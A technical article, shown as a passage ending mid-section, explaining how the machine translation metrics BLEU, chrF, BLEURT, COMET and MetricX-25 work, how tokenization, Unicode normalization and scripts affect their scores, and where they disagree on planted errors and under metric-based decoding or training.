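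The change of base model also helped languages without training ratings. Pu and colleagues used a measure similar to Kendall's tau that leaves out pairs whose human ratings differ by less than 25 points out of 100. Compared with the first multilingual extension, the new model gained 8.4 points for Japanese and a little over two each for Polish and Tamil. It gained between 0.4 and 1.7 for Czech, German, Russian and Chinese, which had training ratings. Three languages are a small sample, and all three have plenty of text online. That year's test also included Inuktitut, but the paper reports no results for translation into it because RemBERT doesn't cover its script.

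### Smaller versions and what they lose

Without a graphics processor, BLEURT-20 takes about 80 minutes to score 1,000 pairs, so Google also offers three compressed versions. It made them by *distillation*, in which a smaller network learns to reproduce the full model's scores. Pu and colleagues created more than 80 million pairs for this purpose by altering Wikipedia sentences in 13 languages. The agreement figures below are for WMT's 2020 test.

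| Version | Weights | Agreement, into English | Agreement, out of English | Minutes per 1,000 pairs, without / with graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 579 million | 0.228 | 0.520 | 80.4 / 3.8 |
| 12 layers | 167 million | 0.219 | 0.467 | 24.4 / 1.2 |
| 6 layers | 45 million | 0.211 | 0.429 | 5.4 / 0.4 |
| 3 layers | 30 million | 0.191 | 0.385 | 2.7 / 0.2 |

The smallest version is about 30 times faster than the full model without a graphics processor, but loses 16% of the full model's agreement with human judgement for translation into English and 26% for translation out of English. The losses vary more between individual languages. Pu and colleagues found that a three-layer network of this kind lost about 40% of the full model's agreement for Czech, Polish and Russian, 18% for Chinese, 13% for Japanese and 10% for Tamil. A developer who tested a small version on Tamil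 would therefore greatly overestimate its performance on Czech.

The small networks seem to have too little capacity for 104 languages. When Pu and colleagues pretrained them on 18 languages instead, agreement with human judgement improved in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also trained five small networks, each for a group of related or neighbouring languages. The 12-layer versions kept 92.6% of the full model's agreement with human judgement on translations out of English, compared with about 90% for the single 12-layer network that Google released.

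### What a score means

BLEURT-20's scores run roughly from 0, for random output, to 1, for a perfect translation. The final layer's output has no upper or lower limit, so some scores fall slightly outside that range. A score of 0.7 is a predicted rating on a scale determined by the training data. It doesn't mean that 70% of the translation is correct or that 70% of readers would accept it.

Those ratings came mostly from direct assessment, and raters usually judged how well the output expressed the meaning of the reference. BLEURT therefore measures meaning in principle, but Google Research notes that the ratings also closely tracked fluency, and that the artificial data further blurs the distinction between the two. A low score could reflect wrong meaning or clumsy wording, and BLEURT doesn't mark errors to show which.

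The raters' limitations also carry over to BLEURT. Most people who provided WMT's direct assessments were not professional translators, and in 2020 their rankings of systems sometimes contradicted those of professionals. BLEURT-20 learned from ratings from earlier years, when the systems were weaker and perhaps easier to rank, but a network that imitated its training ratings perfectly would also copy their mistakes.

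Unlike BLEU, the BLEURT score for a whole test set is the average of its segment scores, so a user can see which segments lowered it. Google Research recommends relying on the average because scores for single sentences are noisy.

BLEURT-20 accepts up to 512 tokens, including the reference, the candidate and three special tokens, which leaves about 250 tokens for each text. The software cuts off anything beyond the limit without scoring it. The English version that Google used to recommend accepts only 128 tokens, which is too few for many paragraphs.

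### Why scores from different checkpoints don't mix

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a trained network, and each BLEURT checkpoint is a separate metric with its own scale. In the 2020 experiments on WMT data, for example, the human ratings averaged about zero. A network trained on such ratings would give an average translation a score near 0, whereas the same score from BLEURT-20 would suggest random words. The compressed versions imitate BLEURT-20 more closely, but Google Research warns against comparing their scores directly with the full model's.

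A table that says only "BLEURT" leaves out an essential detail, the checkpoint used. Users can easily overlook this because Google's software runs without a named checkpoint, defaulting to a tiny two-layer test model that Google Research calls "very inaccurate" and advises against using.

Even the same checkpoint may not always produce the same score. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports a test that ran one COMET model on the same translations with an old and a newer version of its software. The English–German score rose from 0.796 to 0.837, while the English–Chinese score fell from 0.911 to 0.862. No fixed correction could convert one set of scores into the other. The test didn't include BLEURT, but it is a good reason to record the software version along with the checkpoint.

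### How COMET and MetricX-25 differ

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) appeared in the same year as BLEURT but combines the texts differently. It passes the source, the candidate and the reference separately through a multilingual model, then averages each text's word vectors into a single vector. It multiplies the candidate's vector by each of the other two, number by number, and also takes the differences. A small network turns the results into a score.

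In BLEURT, individual words of the candidate and the reference can influence one another from the first layer on, whereas COMET compares the texts only after reducing each to one vector. But COMET also uses the source, so it has some chance of identifying a correct translation when the reference is wrong.

Rei and colleagues trained one of their models with and without the source text to measure how much it helped. For translation out of English, the source raised agreement with human judgement by 0.024 to 0.051 on a scale like Kendall's tau. This is a fairer estimate than the gain of 0.107 to 0.155 for translation into English, because the training data had English only on the source side, so the model without the source saw no English during this training.

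MetricX-25, Google's entry for WMT in 2025, is closer to BLEURT in design but about 20 times the size of BLEURT-20. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025) adapted it from Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion weights that supports more than 140 languages. The model takes the source, reference and candidate as one labelled text, and a final layer predicts a score from the average of all the token vectors. The labels include the languages, and the dialect where it matters, so that the metric can distinguish a translation into Egyptian Arabic from one into Modern Standard Arabic.

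| | BLEURT-20 | COMET-22 | MetricX-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | RemBERT, 579 million weights | XLM-RoBERTa large, about 550 million | Gemma 3, 12 billion |
| Input | Reference, candidate | Source, reference, candidate | Source, candidate, and reference if available |
| Texts processed | Together | Separately | Together |
| WMT ratings used | DA, 2015–2019 | DA, 2017–2019, plus another collection | DA, 2015–2023, and MQM, 2020–2023 |

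MetricX-25's training data also includes professional MQM ratings. BLEURT-20's training data did not include these. A label in the input determines whether MetricX-25 predicts an MQM or an ESA score. Its artificial training examples are more varied than BLEURT-20's copies and random tokens. They include fluent sentences unrelated to the source, translations with something missing or added, and translations with missing punctuation.

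MetricX-25 is only slightly more accurate with a reference than without one. On English–German data from 2024, it ordered pairs of translations of the same segment correctly 55.5% of the time with a reference and 54.8% without one, under a measure that also counts ties. For Japanese–Chinese, the figures were 57.7% and 56.7%. BLEURT can't produce a score without a reference, so it can't be used for texts that nobody has translated yet.

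MetricX-25 is about the same size as its predecessor but uses a newer language model. It did better than its predecessor on single segments in all three language pairs with MQM ratings. It ranked whole systems better for Japanese–Chinese but worse for English–German and English–Spanish. Juraska and colleagues ran each set-up only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### BLEURT in 2026

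BLEURT is available but no longer under active development, as far as the public record shows. Its recommended checkpoint dates from 2021. As of January 2024, the software index Ecosyste.ms listed the last code change as August 2023. Google's more recent work on translation metrics has gone into MetricX.

WMT's organisers ran BLEURT-20 as a baseline in 2024, when its overall score was 0.686, almost the same as COMET-22's 0.688. They have since dropped BLEURT, while COMET-22 is still on their list for 2026, although the 2024 scores don't suggest that BLEURT was much worse. Papers presenting newer metrics still cite BLEURT, including *PEAR* (2026) and *HydraQE* (2026), but these citations don't show that anyone is using it to score translations.

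BLEURT-20 doesn't change, which makes it convenient for comparing a new system with scores from 2022. But the newest human ratings it was trained on are from 2019, before large language models were commonly used for translation, and every year the translations it scores differ more from the ones in its training data.

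## Setting up the metrics for different scripts and word structures

The committee example is in English, which puts spaces between words, has few grammatical word endings and uses a single script. Many languages differ in at least one of these ways, and for them the default settings can produce a score that is a poor measure of the translation. Before scoring, the user has to choose how the software splits the text and check that the candidate and reference use the same encoding and script.

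### Languages without spaces between words

Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Khmer and Burmese don't put spaces between words. SacreBLEU's default BLEU tokenizer, 13a, splits text at spaces and Western punctuation, so it can treat a whole Chinese sentence as one token.

Suppose the reference is 委员会星期五否决了该提案, "the committee rejected the proposal on Friday". One candidate has 计划 ("plan") instead of 提案 ("proposal"), and another has 通过 ("approved") instead of 否决 ("rejected"). Their BLEU scores depend heavily on the splitting:

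| How the text is split | Tokens in the reference | BLEU with "plan" | BLEU with "approved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (13a) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Into words, by hand | 6 | 76.0 | 0 |
| Into characters (zh) | 12 | 80.7 | 63.4 |

Without splitting, the whole text is a single token, so any difference makes it wrong, and even an exact copy of the reference has no 2-grams to match. When each character is a token, the "plan" candidate shares its first ten characters with the reference, so its 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 10/12, 9/11, 8/10 and 7/9, with a geometric mean of 0.807.

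BLEU also gives higher scores when text is split into characters rather than words. Four Chinese characters often make up only about two words, so a character 4-gram is easier to match than a word 4-gram. The "approved" candidate has no matching word 4-grams but four matching character 4-grams, and it scores 0 BLEU on words and 63.4 on characters.

Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) encountered this effect when testing five commercial systems on health texts in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* Most languages had higher BLEU scores for translation into English than out of it, but Chinese, Burmese and Khmer seemed to show the reverse. The researchers had scored translations into these three languages using character-based tokenizers, which they warn tend to inflate BLEU scores.

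### Choosing a tokenizer for BLEU

SacreBLEU offers several tokenizers. These are the main ones:

| Setting | How it splits the text |
|---|---|
| 13a | At spaces and Western punctuation |
| zh | Each Chinese character separately, and everything else as in 13a |
| ja-mecab | Into Japanese words and word parts, using a program called MeCab |
| ko-mecab | Into Korean words and word parts, using a Korean version of MeCab |
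| char | Every character separately, in any language |
| flores200 | Into pieces from a vocabulary learned from about 200 languages |

Korean does use spaces, but it attaches particles and endings to words, and ko-mecab separates them.

In SacreBLEU's documentation, the same Japanese translations get a BLEU score of 2.1 with the 13a tokenizer and 14.5 with ja-mecab. A reader who saw only the first score would think the system had failed almost completely. SacreBLEU doesn't detect the language from the text, so it uses the right tokenizer for Chinese, Japanese or Korean only if the user specifies the language pair or the tokenizer.

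Thai, Khmer and Burmese have no dedicated setting, which leaves char and flores200. A user could also run a separate word-splitting program first, but the score would then depend on that program too. *PrahokBART* (2025), a paper on a Khmer language model, found that splitting text into words before dividing it into smaller pieces produced longer sequences than dividing it directly, so BLEU would count different n-grams in each case.

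### spBLEU

*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) introduced spBLEU, which applies ordinary BLEU to subword pieces so that researchers don't need a different tokenizer for every language. The pieces come from a 256,000-piece vocabulary that the program SentencePiece learned from text in 101 languages. Languages with less text were sampled more heavily to give them a fair share of the vocabulary. SentencePiece treats a sentence as a sequence of characters, so it doesn't need spaces between words.

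The benchmark's developers compared spBLEU with BLEU under each language's usual tokenizer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.99 for French, Italian, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. Character-level BLEU matched this for the first four languages but reached only 0.75 for Chinese. For Tamil, the correlation was 0.41 for spBLEU and 0.31 for character-level BLEU, so the choice of tokenizer can considerably change how Tamil systems rank.

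They also compared the rankings with human ones from WMT's 2020 test, using Kendall's tau:

| Translation from English into | Systems | spBLEU | BLEU with the usual tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pashto | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 8 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Chinese | 7 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

With so few systems, these differences mean that only one or two pairs of systems are ranked in a different order. spBLEU seems to be about as good as BLEU here, and its main advantage is convenience. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), for example, used it to avoid adding to the list of languages that needed character splitting.

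The vocabulary doesn't cover every language equally well. A tokenizer trained on little or no text in a language tends to split that language's words into very short pieces, which match more easily and can raise the score without the translation being any better. *Toucan* (2024), a project on translation between African languages, found that spBLEU covered only 23 of the 43 languages in the project's test set. The project trained a new tokenizer on 1,003 languages, 614 of them African, and called the resulting metric spBLEU-1K.

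The name "spBLEU" is also ambiguous, because SacreBLEU includes both the original vocabulary (flores101) and a later one (flores200). According to the release notes in Safety's *Sacrebleu*, a warning was added telling users who select the tokenizer by its old name, "spm", to use "flores101" instead. Lavie and colleagues used flores200 at WMT in 2025.

### Why chrF++ needs word boundaries

Plain chrF needs no tokenizer, and it gives the Chinese candidate with "plan" 78.2. chrF++ adds word n-grams, and Popović's script for it, *chrF pp*, splits text into words at spaces, so the whole Chinese sentence counts as one word. That word doesn't match the reference, so word precision and recall are both zero, and there are no word 2-grams. SacreBLEU leaves out n-gram lengths that don't occur, so it averages the results for the six character n-gram lengths and the zero for single words, and the score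 falls to 67.1.

For Chinese, Burmese and Khmer, the word part of chrF++ becomes an all-or-nothing test of the whole sentence. One wrong character lowers the word score as much as a completely wrong translation, and a stray space can change the result. Bansal and colleagues therefore used plain chrF for these three languages and chrF++ for their others.

### Languages with many word forms

Finnish uses spaces, but a single Finnish word can express what takes several words in English. *Talossani* ("in my house") combines *talo* ("house"), *-ssa* ("in") and *-ni* ("my"). If the reference has *talossani* and the candidate has *talossa* ("in the house"), the words don't match. In English, "in the house" would still match two of the three words in "in my house".

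chrF gives the Finnish candidate partial credit. All its n-grams occur in the reference, so its precision is 1 at every length. Its recall is lower because *-ni* is missing:

| Length | n-grams in *talossa*, all matching | n-grams in *talossani* | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 0.778 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 0.714 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.600 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.500 |

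The average recall is 0.668, and the score is 5 × 1 × 0.668 / (4 × 1 + 0.668) = 0.716, or 71.6.

This credit is reasonable if the context makes clear whose house it is. Spoken Finnish often drops the ending anyway and uses a separate word for "my". But chrF can't tell a harmless difference in form from a harmful one, as other candidates for *talossani* show:

| Candidate | Meaning | Word match | chrF |
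|---|---|---|---|
| *talossa* | in the house | 0 | 71.6 |
| *talossamme* | in our house | 0 | 64.8 |
| *talostani* | from my house | 0 | 45.7 |
| *kodissani* | in my home | 0 | 35.5 |

"In our house" has the wrong possessive and "from my house" reverses the direction, yet both score higher than "in my home", which would be a good translation in many contexts. In a full sentence, the wrong ending would affect only a few n-grams, so it would lower the score much less than these single-word examples suggest.

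Turkic languages also build long words from many endings. *Evaluating Multiway Multilingual NMT in the Turkic Languages* (2021) compared BLEU and chrF scores on whole test sets for many translation systems. For translation into non-Turkic languages, the relation between the two scores was almost linear, with a correlation of 0.98. For translation into Turkic languages, the correlation was 0.87, and the same BLEU score went with a higher chrF score than it did in the other direction. The rank correlation was still 0.92, so the same system would usually score best on both metrics. The researchers suspected that BLEU underestimates the quality of Turkic output, but their human ratings covered too few language pairs to confirm it.

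A chrF score far above the BLEU score doesn't always show that a model handles word forms well. In *Nsanku* (2026), a test of 19 language models on Ghanaian languages, one of the weaker models scored 4.15 on BLEU and 19.91 on chrF. One of the strongest scored 24.60 and 29.16, a much smaller gap. *Nsanku* interprets the higher chrF scores as a sign that the models preserve word structure better than exact words. For the weak model, chance is at least as likely an explanation, because chrF gives even unrelated sentences some credit for shared letters.

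### Accents, tone marks and vowel signs

Two texts can look identical but consist of different characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows two ways of encoding an accented letter. For example, "é" can be a single character (*composed*) or a plain "e" followed by an accent (*decomposed*). *Normalization* converts the whole text to one form. The two most common forms are NFC, which composes characters where Unicode allows it, and NFD, which decomposes them.

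The choice changes the number of characters that chrF counts:

| Text | Meaning | Characters in NFC | Characters in NFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese *tiếng Việt*, without the space | Vietnamese language | 9 | 13 |
| Yoruba *ọ̀rọ̀* | word | 5 | 7 |
| Bengali কোন | which | 3 | 4 |
| Hindi लड़का | boy | 5 | 5 |

NFC doesn't always produce one character per visible letter. Yoruba "ọ̀" has both a dot below and a tone mark, and Unicode has no single character for the combination. In Hindi and Bengali, most vowels after a consonant are written as signs that chrF counts as separate characters. NFC increases the count for some Hindi letters. The word for "boy" has four characters if its ड़ is stored as a single character, but five after NFC or NFD, because both split ड़ into a base letter and a dot.

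If the candidate and reference use different Unicode normalization forms, a perfect translation can get a very low score. If the reference has *tiếng Việt* in NFC and the candidate has the same words in NFD, neither word matches and BLEU is zero. chrF still matches a few runs of unaccented letters, such as "ngVi", and gives 26.2. SacreBLEU's documentation describes the preprocessing for chrF as minimal to none, so users should normalize both texts themselves.

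The normalization form also affects how much a wrong tone lowers the score, even when both texts use the same form. In Vietnamese, *má* can mean "mother" and *mà* means "but". If the reference is *má* and the candidate is *mà*, chrF is 25.0 in NFC, where only the "m" matches. In NFD the plain "a" also matches, and the score rises to 38.9. NFC is usually the better choice where tone marks distinguish words, because a letter with the wrong mark counts as a mismatch wherever a composed character exists.

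Vowel signs can also cause trouble for tokenizers. Unicode classes many of them as marks instead of letters, so a program that defines a word as a run of letters splits Indic words at those signs. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) found that the letters-only rule in the language model Llama 3 split Telugu text into 3.16 times as many pieces as a repaired rule did. A home-made word splitter with the same flaw would make BLEU compare fragments of words, which would probably raise the score.

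### The same language in two scripts

Serbian readers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. "The committee rejected the proposal on Friday" is *Odbor je odbio predlog u petak.* in Latin letters and *Одбор је одбио предлог у петак.* in Cyrillic. Letters such as "o", "e" and "a" look the same in both alphabets but are different characters in Unicode, so the two sentences share only the full stop. If one sentence is the candidate and the other is the reference, chrF is 0.6 and BLEU is zero, although every word is correct.

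Whether this score is fair depends on the task. WMT asked for Serbian in Cyrillic in 2025, so a Latin translation failed to follow the instructions. If either script is acceptable, the user should convert both texts to the same one before scoring. Converting to Latin is safer, because each Cyrillic letter has a fixed Latin equivalent. When converting to Cyrillic, "nj" usually becomes the single letter "њ", but in *injekcija* ("injection") it stands for two separate letters. The program also has to recognize foreign names that should stay in Latin letters.

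Other pairs of scripts are harder to convert. Tajik, in Cyrillic, and Farsi, in the Perso-Arabic script, are closely related, but Farsi usually leaves out short vowels, so letter-by-letter replacement doesn't work. *ParsTranslit* (2025) trained a model for this conversion and evaluated it with chrF, among other measures. Ignoring spaces noticeably raised the share of outputs that matched the reference exactly. chrF removes spaces by default, so these spacing differences don't lower its scores.

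Converting the script doesn't help when the output is in the wrong variety of a language. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote Sorani Kurdish when asked for Kurmanji. The two varieties differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as, usually, in script, so a low score is appropriate even after conversion. Readers can't tell the cause from the score alone, but an automatic check of language and script before scoring would catch both this problem and the Serbian one.

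### How BLEURT splits text

BLEURT-20 has no tokenizer setting because the network works only with the vocabulary it was trained on. Its vocabulary of about 250,000 pieces comes from RemBERT. According to *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* (2020), the paper that introduced RemBERT, the vocabulary was built with SentencePiece, which spBLEU also uses. A common word may be a single piece, while a rare word or one with many endings is split into several. Unlike BLEU, BLEURT doesn't count matching pieces, so splitting two related word forms differently doesn't automatically lower the score.

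Very fine splitting still makes the network's task harder. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* (2026) tested RemBERT on Cham, Khmer and Tay-Nung, three minority languages of Vietnam. In Tay-Nung, 44.5% of tokens continued a word that an earlier token had begun. After the researchers added new pieces to the vocabulary, RemBERT's accuracy at classifying texts in the three languages rose from 3% to 14.5%. That is still very low, so splitting was only part of the problem.

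In the worst case, the tokenizer can't represent the text at all. *What are the limits of cross-lingual dense passage retrieval for low-resource languages?* (2024) found that the tokenizer of mBERT, the model behind the first multilingual BLEURT, turned an unspaced stretch of Khmer into one "unknown" token. If this happened to both the candidate and the reference, the metric would receive identical inputs and could give a bad translation a good score. Using an extended vocabulary with a newer version of the software fixed the Khmer problem. BLEURT-20 has a different tokenizer, but its base model doesn't cover the Inuktitut script, so a score for text in that script would be meaningless.

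Tokenization also determines how much text fits within BLEURT-20's limit of about 250 tokens each for the reference and the candidate. Multilingual tokenizers need more tokens for the same content in some languages than in others, a difference that *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) calls a token premium. *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026) found that Chinese sentences took 1.71 times as many tokens as English ones with the same content. The ratio will differ for RemBERT, the model BLEURT-20 is built on, but at that rate 250 Chinese tokens would hold about as much content as 150 English tokens.

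A paragraph that fits in English may therefore lose its ending in another language, so a missing or badly translated last sentence may not affect the score. Users should count the tokens with BLEURT's own tokenizer and divide long texts into shorter matching segments.

### How much information a character carries

Even with the right settings, chrF doesn't measure the same amount of content in every script. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, compared texts with the same content in 1,155 languages and found that Burmese took 5.10 times as many bytes as English. Burmese characters take three bytes each in the standard encoding and plain Latin letters take one, so the Burmese text has roughly 1.7 times as many characters. Chinese characters also take three bytes, but *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* found that Chinese sentences need only 0.94 times as many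 bytes as English ones, so they have about a third as many characters.

The longest n-gram in chrF is six characters. By these estimates, six Chinese characters carry about as much content as 19 English characters, or several words, while six Burmese characters carry only as much as three or four English ones. chrF is therefore closer to a word-based metric in Chinese than in Burmese, where it compares much smaller fragments.

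Scripts with few distinct characters also produce more matches by chance. "My sister bought a new bicycle yesterday" gets a chrF of about 13 against the English committee sentence. A Chinese version, 我姐姐昨天买了一辆新自行车, shares only the character 了 with the Chinese reference and gets 1.4.

Scores mix these effects with differences in translation quality. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024) reports chrF++ scores for machine translation in Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, of 42.4 in Latin script and 18.4 in Arabic script. The translations in Arabic script may well be much worse, since models have probably seen less text of that kind, but the scores don't show how much of the gap comes from quality and how much from the script.

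In the committee sentences, reversing the decision lowers chrF to 80.0 in English but to 50.0 in Chinese, where the two verbs have no characters in common. Changing "proposal" to "plan", which barely affects the meaning, gives 78.2 in Chinese, so a correct Chinese translation scores slightly lower than an English one with the opposite meaning.

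## Errors on which the three metrics disagree

BLEU, chrF and BLEURT disagree when they rank two translations, or two systems, differently. The cause is often a particular kind of error or a harmless difference in wording, and the pattern of scores helps identify it.

### Tests with planted errors

A *challenge set* is a collection of translation pairs in which one translation is known to be worse in a specific way. A metric passes a pair if it scores the better translation higher.

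In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 English translations, 100 from each of ten source languages. Most were produced by Google Translate and then checked by hand. Making 35 kinds of change, one at a time, gave about 31,000 pairs of original and altered translations. Each metric scored both translations in a pair against a human reference, and a tie counted as a failure. BLEU put 78.7% of the pairs in the right order, chrF 87.5% and BLEURT-20 98.1%.

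These percentages don't show how far the scores fall. The study's t-values give a rough idea, because they can be converted into the average drop divided by the usual spread of a metric's scores across sentences:

| Change to the translation | Right order: BLEU | chrF | BLEURT-20 | Drop in standard deviations: BLEU | chrF | BLEURT-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase left out | 79.2% | 93.1% | 97.1% | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
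| Word replaced by its opposite | 65.4% | 83.8% | 98.7% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| Statement negated | 91.3% | 90.8% | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1.86 |
| Name replaced | 90.5% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 0.38 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Number replaced | 89.0% | 96.5% | 98.7% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Last word written four times | 95.7% | 97.6% | 99.9% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 2.28 |

BLEURT-20 does best in every row. But all the translations are into English, the language it had the most training ratings for, so its results in other languages could be worse.

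Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) cover many more languages in *ACES*, with 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of error. They entered the set in WMT's 2022 test of metrics, and *ACES* (2023) describes its reuse the following year. In many examples even the better translation has faults, as it would in practice. After testing a wide range of metrics, Amrhein and colleagues advised developers to rely less on overlap with the reference and more on the source.

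One of their examples shows why the source matters. A German sentence says that the manager fired a baker, using the feminine word for "baker". The reference, "The manager fired the baker.", doesn't give the baker's sex. One candidate has "the female baker" and the other "the male baker". BLEU gives both 48.9, because each adds one word to the reference. chrF gives the wrong candidate, "the male baker", 88.4 and the right one 86.8, because "male" is shorter than "female". BLEURT doesn't use the source either, so it could only rank the right candidate higher by luck.

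### Paraphrases

A valid paraphrase shouldn't lower the score, but only BLEURT of the three metrics is designed to recognize one. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence about a foreseeable outbreak. One human translator wrote that it occurred "predictably", another that it happened "on cue", and a translation system that it came "with announcement", which is literal and wrong. If the first version is the reference, the other two each share only "The outbreak" and some punctuation with it, so BLEU has almost no basis for telling the good translation from the bad one.

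The same study compared a second human translation with machine output on a whole English–German test set. Professional raters gave the human translation an average MQM penalty of 0.39 points per segment and the machine output 2.03. BLEU scored the machine output higher (34.3 against 31.5), as did chrF (62.5 against 60.9). BLEURT scored the human translation higher (75.6 against 71.6, with scores multiplied by 100).

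For German–English, the human translation contained critical errors and received a slightly higher penalty than the machine translation (0.45 against 0.35). BLEU and chrF again ranked the machine translation higher, this time correctly, while BLEURT scored the two almost equally. The correct ranking may have been accidental, since Freitag and colleagues note that BLEU often scores machine output above a second human translation.

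### Changed word order

A change in word order should lower the score only if it changes the meaning or makes the sentence hard to read. If the reference is "the dog bit the man yesterday", moving "yesterday" to the front is harmless, and the candidate scores 79.5 on BLEU and 87.7 on chrF. If the reference is "the dog bit the man", the candidate "the man bit the dog" scores 35.4 on BLEU with smoothing and 72.8 on chrF.

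BLEU and chrF give the harmful change a lower score, but only because it breaks up more n-grams in a short sentence. In a long sentence, swapping two nouns would lower the score much less, and the result could easily score higher than a harmless rearrangement. BLEURT should be able to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones because it processes the words of both texts in context.

The clearest result in DEMETR is that all three metrics scored every sentence with completely shuffled words below the original. This shows that they can detect nonsense, but not that they can detect when a fluent sentence has its subject and object reversed.

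### Word endings

A metric should penalize a wrong word ending lightly when the meaning is still clear and heavily when the ending changes who did what. BLEU and chrF can't distinguish these cases, as the Finnish examples for "in my house" showed, though BLEURT may be able to.

DEMETR includes a few English errors of this kind, such as "administrate" for "administration" and "her" for "she". Karpinska and colleagues class these as minor, along with errors such as typos and missing punctuation. Across all minor errors, BLEU got 72.5% of the pairs right, chrF 81.2% and BLEURT-20 98.0%. These results are weak evidence about languages such as Finnish or Turkish, where endings carry much more grammatical information.

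### Omissions

All three metrics should score a translation lower when it omits part of the source, and chrF's emphasis on recall helps it do this. In DEMETR, BLEU missed about a fifth of the omitted phrases, while chrF missed 7% and BLEURT-20 3%.

BLEU can fail to penalize an omission when the missing words didn't match the reference anyway. Deleting them raises precision, and the brevity penalty has no effect if the candidate is still long enough. Omissions of a single word are even harder to detect. When the missing word was an adjective or adverb, the seven overlap and edit-distance metrics in the study each got between 54% and 84% of the pairs right.

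ACES tests omissions in more languages. A program removes a phrase from the source sentence and translates both the full and the shortened version. The translation of the shortened version lacks something in the full source, such as the "interesting cities on the Danube" in a sentence about boat trips. Amrhein and colleagues did this for 46 languages paired with English and for ten other language pairs.

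### Wrong names and numbers

A wrong name or number is a serious error that may change only a few characters. BLEURT-20 detected every replaced name in DEMETR and chrF detected 98.7%. Names usually differ in most of their letters, which makes a replacement easier for chrF to detect.

BLEURT-20 usually ranks a correct translation above one with a wrong number, but the penalty is small. In one example, the founding year of a consulate changes from 1979 to 1997, which contains the same four digits. BLEURT-20 scored the correct version higher in 98.7% of the number pairs, compared with 80.4% for the COMET model in the study. But its score fell by only 0.67 standard deviations, less than a third of the drop for a word written four times. A reader might believe the wrong year, though they would notice the repeated word at once.

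Karpinska and colleagues also measured each neural metric's drop in score as a share of its drop for an empty translation. For a wrong number, the share was at most 7%. A system that gets numbers wrong could therefore make up for it with slightly better style, even on BLEURT. It is safer to extract the numbers from the source and the candidate with a program and compare them directly.

### Negation and opposites

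A metric should penalize a reversed meaning more than almost any other single-word error. BLEU did much better on negated statements (91.3%) than on words replaced by their opposites (65.4%), but the difference has little to do with meaning. Changing "recommended" to "didn't recommend" adds a word, and the extra n-grams usually lower the score. Replacing "pain" with "pleasure" adds no words, so if neither word is in the reference, the score stays the same and the tie counts as a failure.

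chrF has a similar weakness, as the committee example showed. In DEMETR, a negated statement lowered chrF by 0.22 standard deviations, while a missing phrase lowered it by 0.75. For BLEURT-20 the order was reversed, at 1.86 and 1.22. If one translation leaves out a phrase and another says the opposite of the source, chrF will therefore tend to favour the second and BLEURT the first.

### Fluent text unrelated to the source

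An unrelated sentence should score near the bottom of the scale, however well written it is. In DEMETR, all three metrics scored the unrelated English sentences below the real translations every time. But those were ordinary sentences, not chosen to score high, and a system optimized for a metric can find much more misleading ones.

### Choosing translations by their BLEURT score

A translation system can produce many different translations of the same sentence, and it normally returns one that it calculates to be highly probable. Freitag and colleagues used a metric to choose instead. For each source sentence they drew 1,000 translations at random from the system. They then scored each one against all 1,000, treating them as if they were references, and kept the translation h with the highest average:

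average score of h = (1/1000) × Σ metric(h, y), summed over the 1,000 translations y

This method, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, favours a translation that agrees with the others in the way the metric measures agreement. With BLEURT it takes a million calculations per source sentence. The version of BLEURT they used has the same base model as BLEURT-20 and learned from WMT ratings from the same years. These are the English–German results, with BLEURT again multiplied by 100:

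| Translation | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | MQM penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's normal output | 34.3 | 62.5 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| Chosen by BLEU | 34.7 | 62.5 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| Chosen by chrF | 34.2 | 64.1 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 25.4 | 57.7 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 60.9 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Choosing translations by BLEURT lowered BLEU by 8.9 points, yet professional raters found them significantly better. Major errors in terminology or wording that didn't suit the context fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions fell from 18 to 7. BLEU fell because the chosen translations used less common wording, which is less likely to match a reference. For German–English, BLEU fell by 4.7 points and the MQM penalty improved from 0.35 to 0.27, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

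The English–German translations chosen using BLEURT had higher BLEURT scores than the human translation, although their MQM penalty was more than four times as high. When a metric is used to select output, its score overstates the quality of that output.

### Training a system on BLEURT

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, went further and used metrics to train translation systems. They first trained a system on human translations in the usual way. In a second stage, the system produced 12 candidates for each source sentence, a metric scored them against the reference, and training made high-scoring candidates more probable. The training minimizes this quantity:

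risk = Σ P(candidate | source) × loss(candidate, reference)

P is the probability that the system gives a candidate, and the loss is high when the metric score is low. Yan and colleagues applied this to six language directions. These are the relative changes after training on BLEURT-20:

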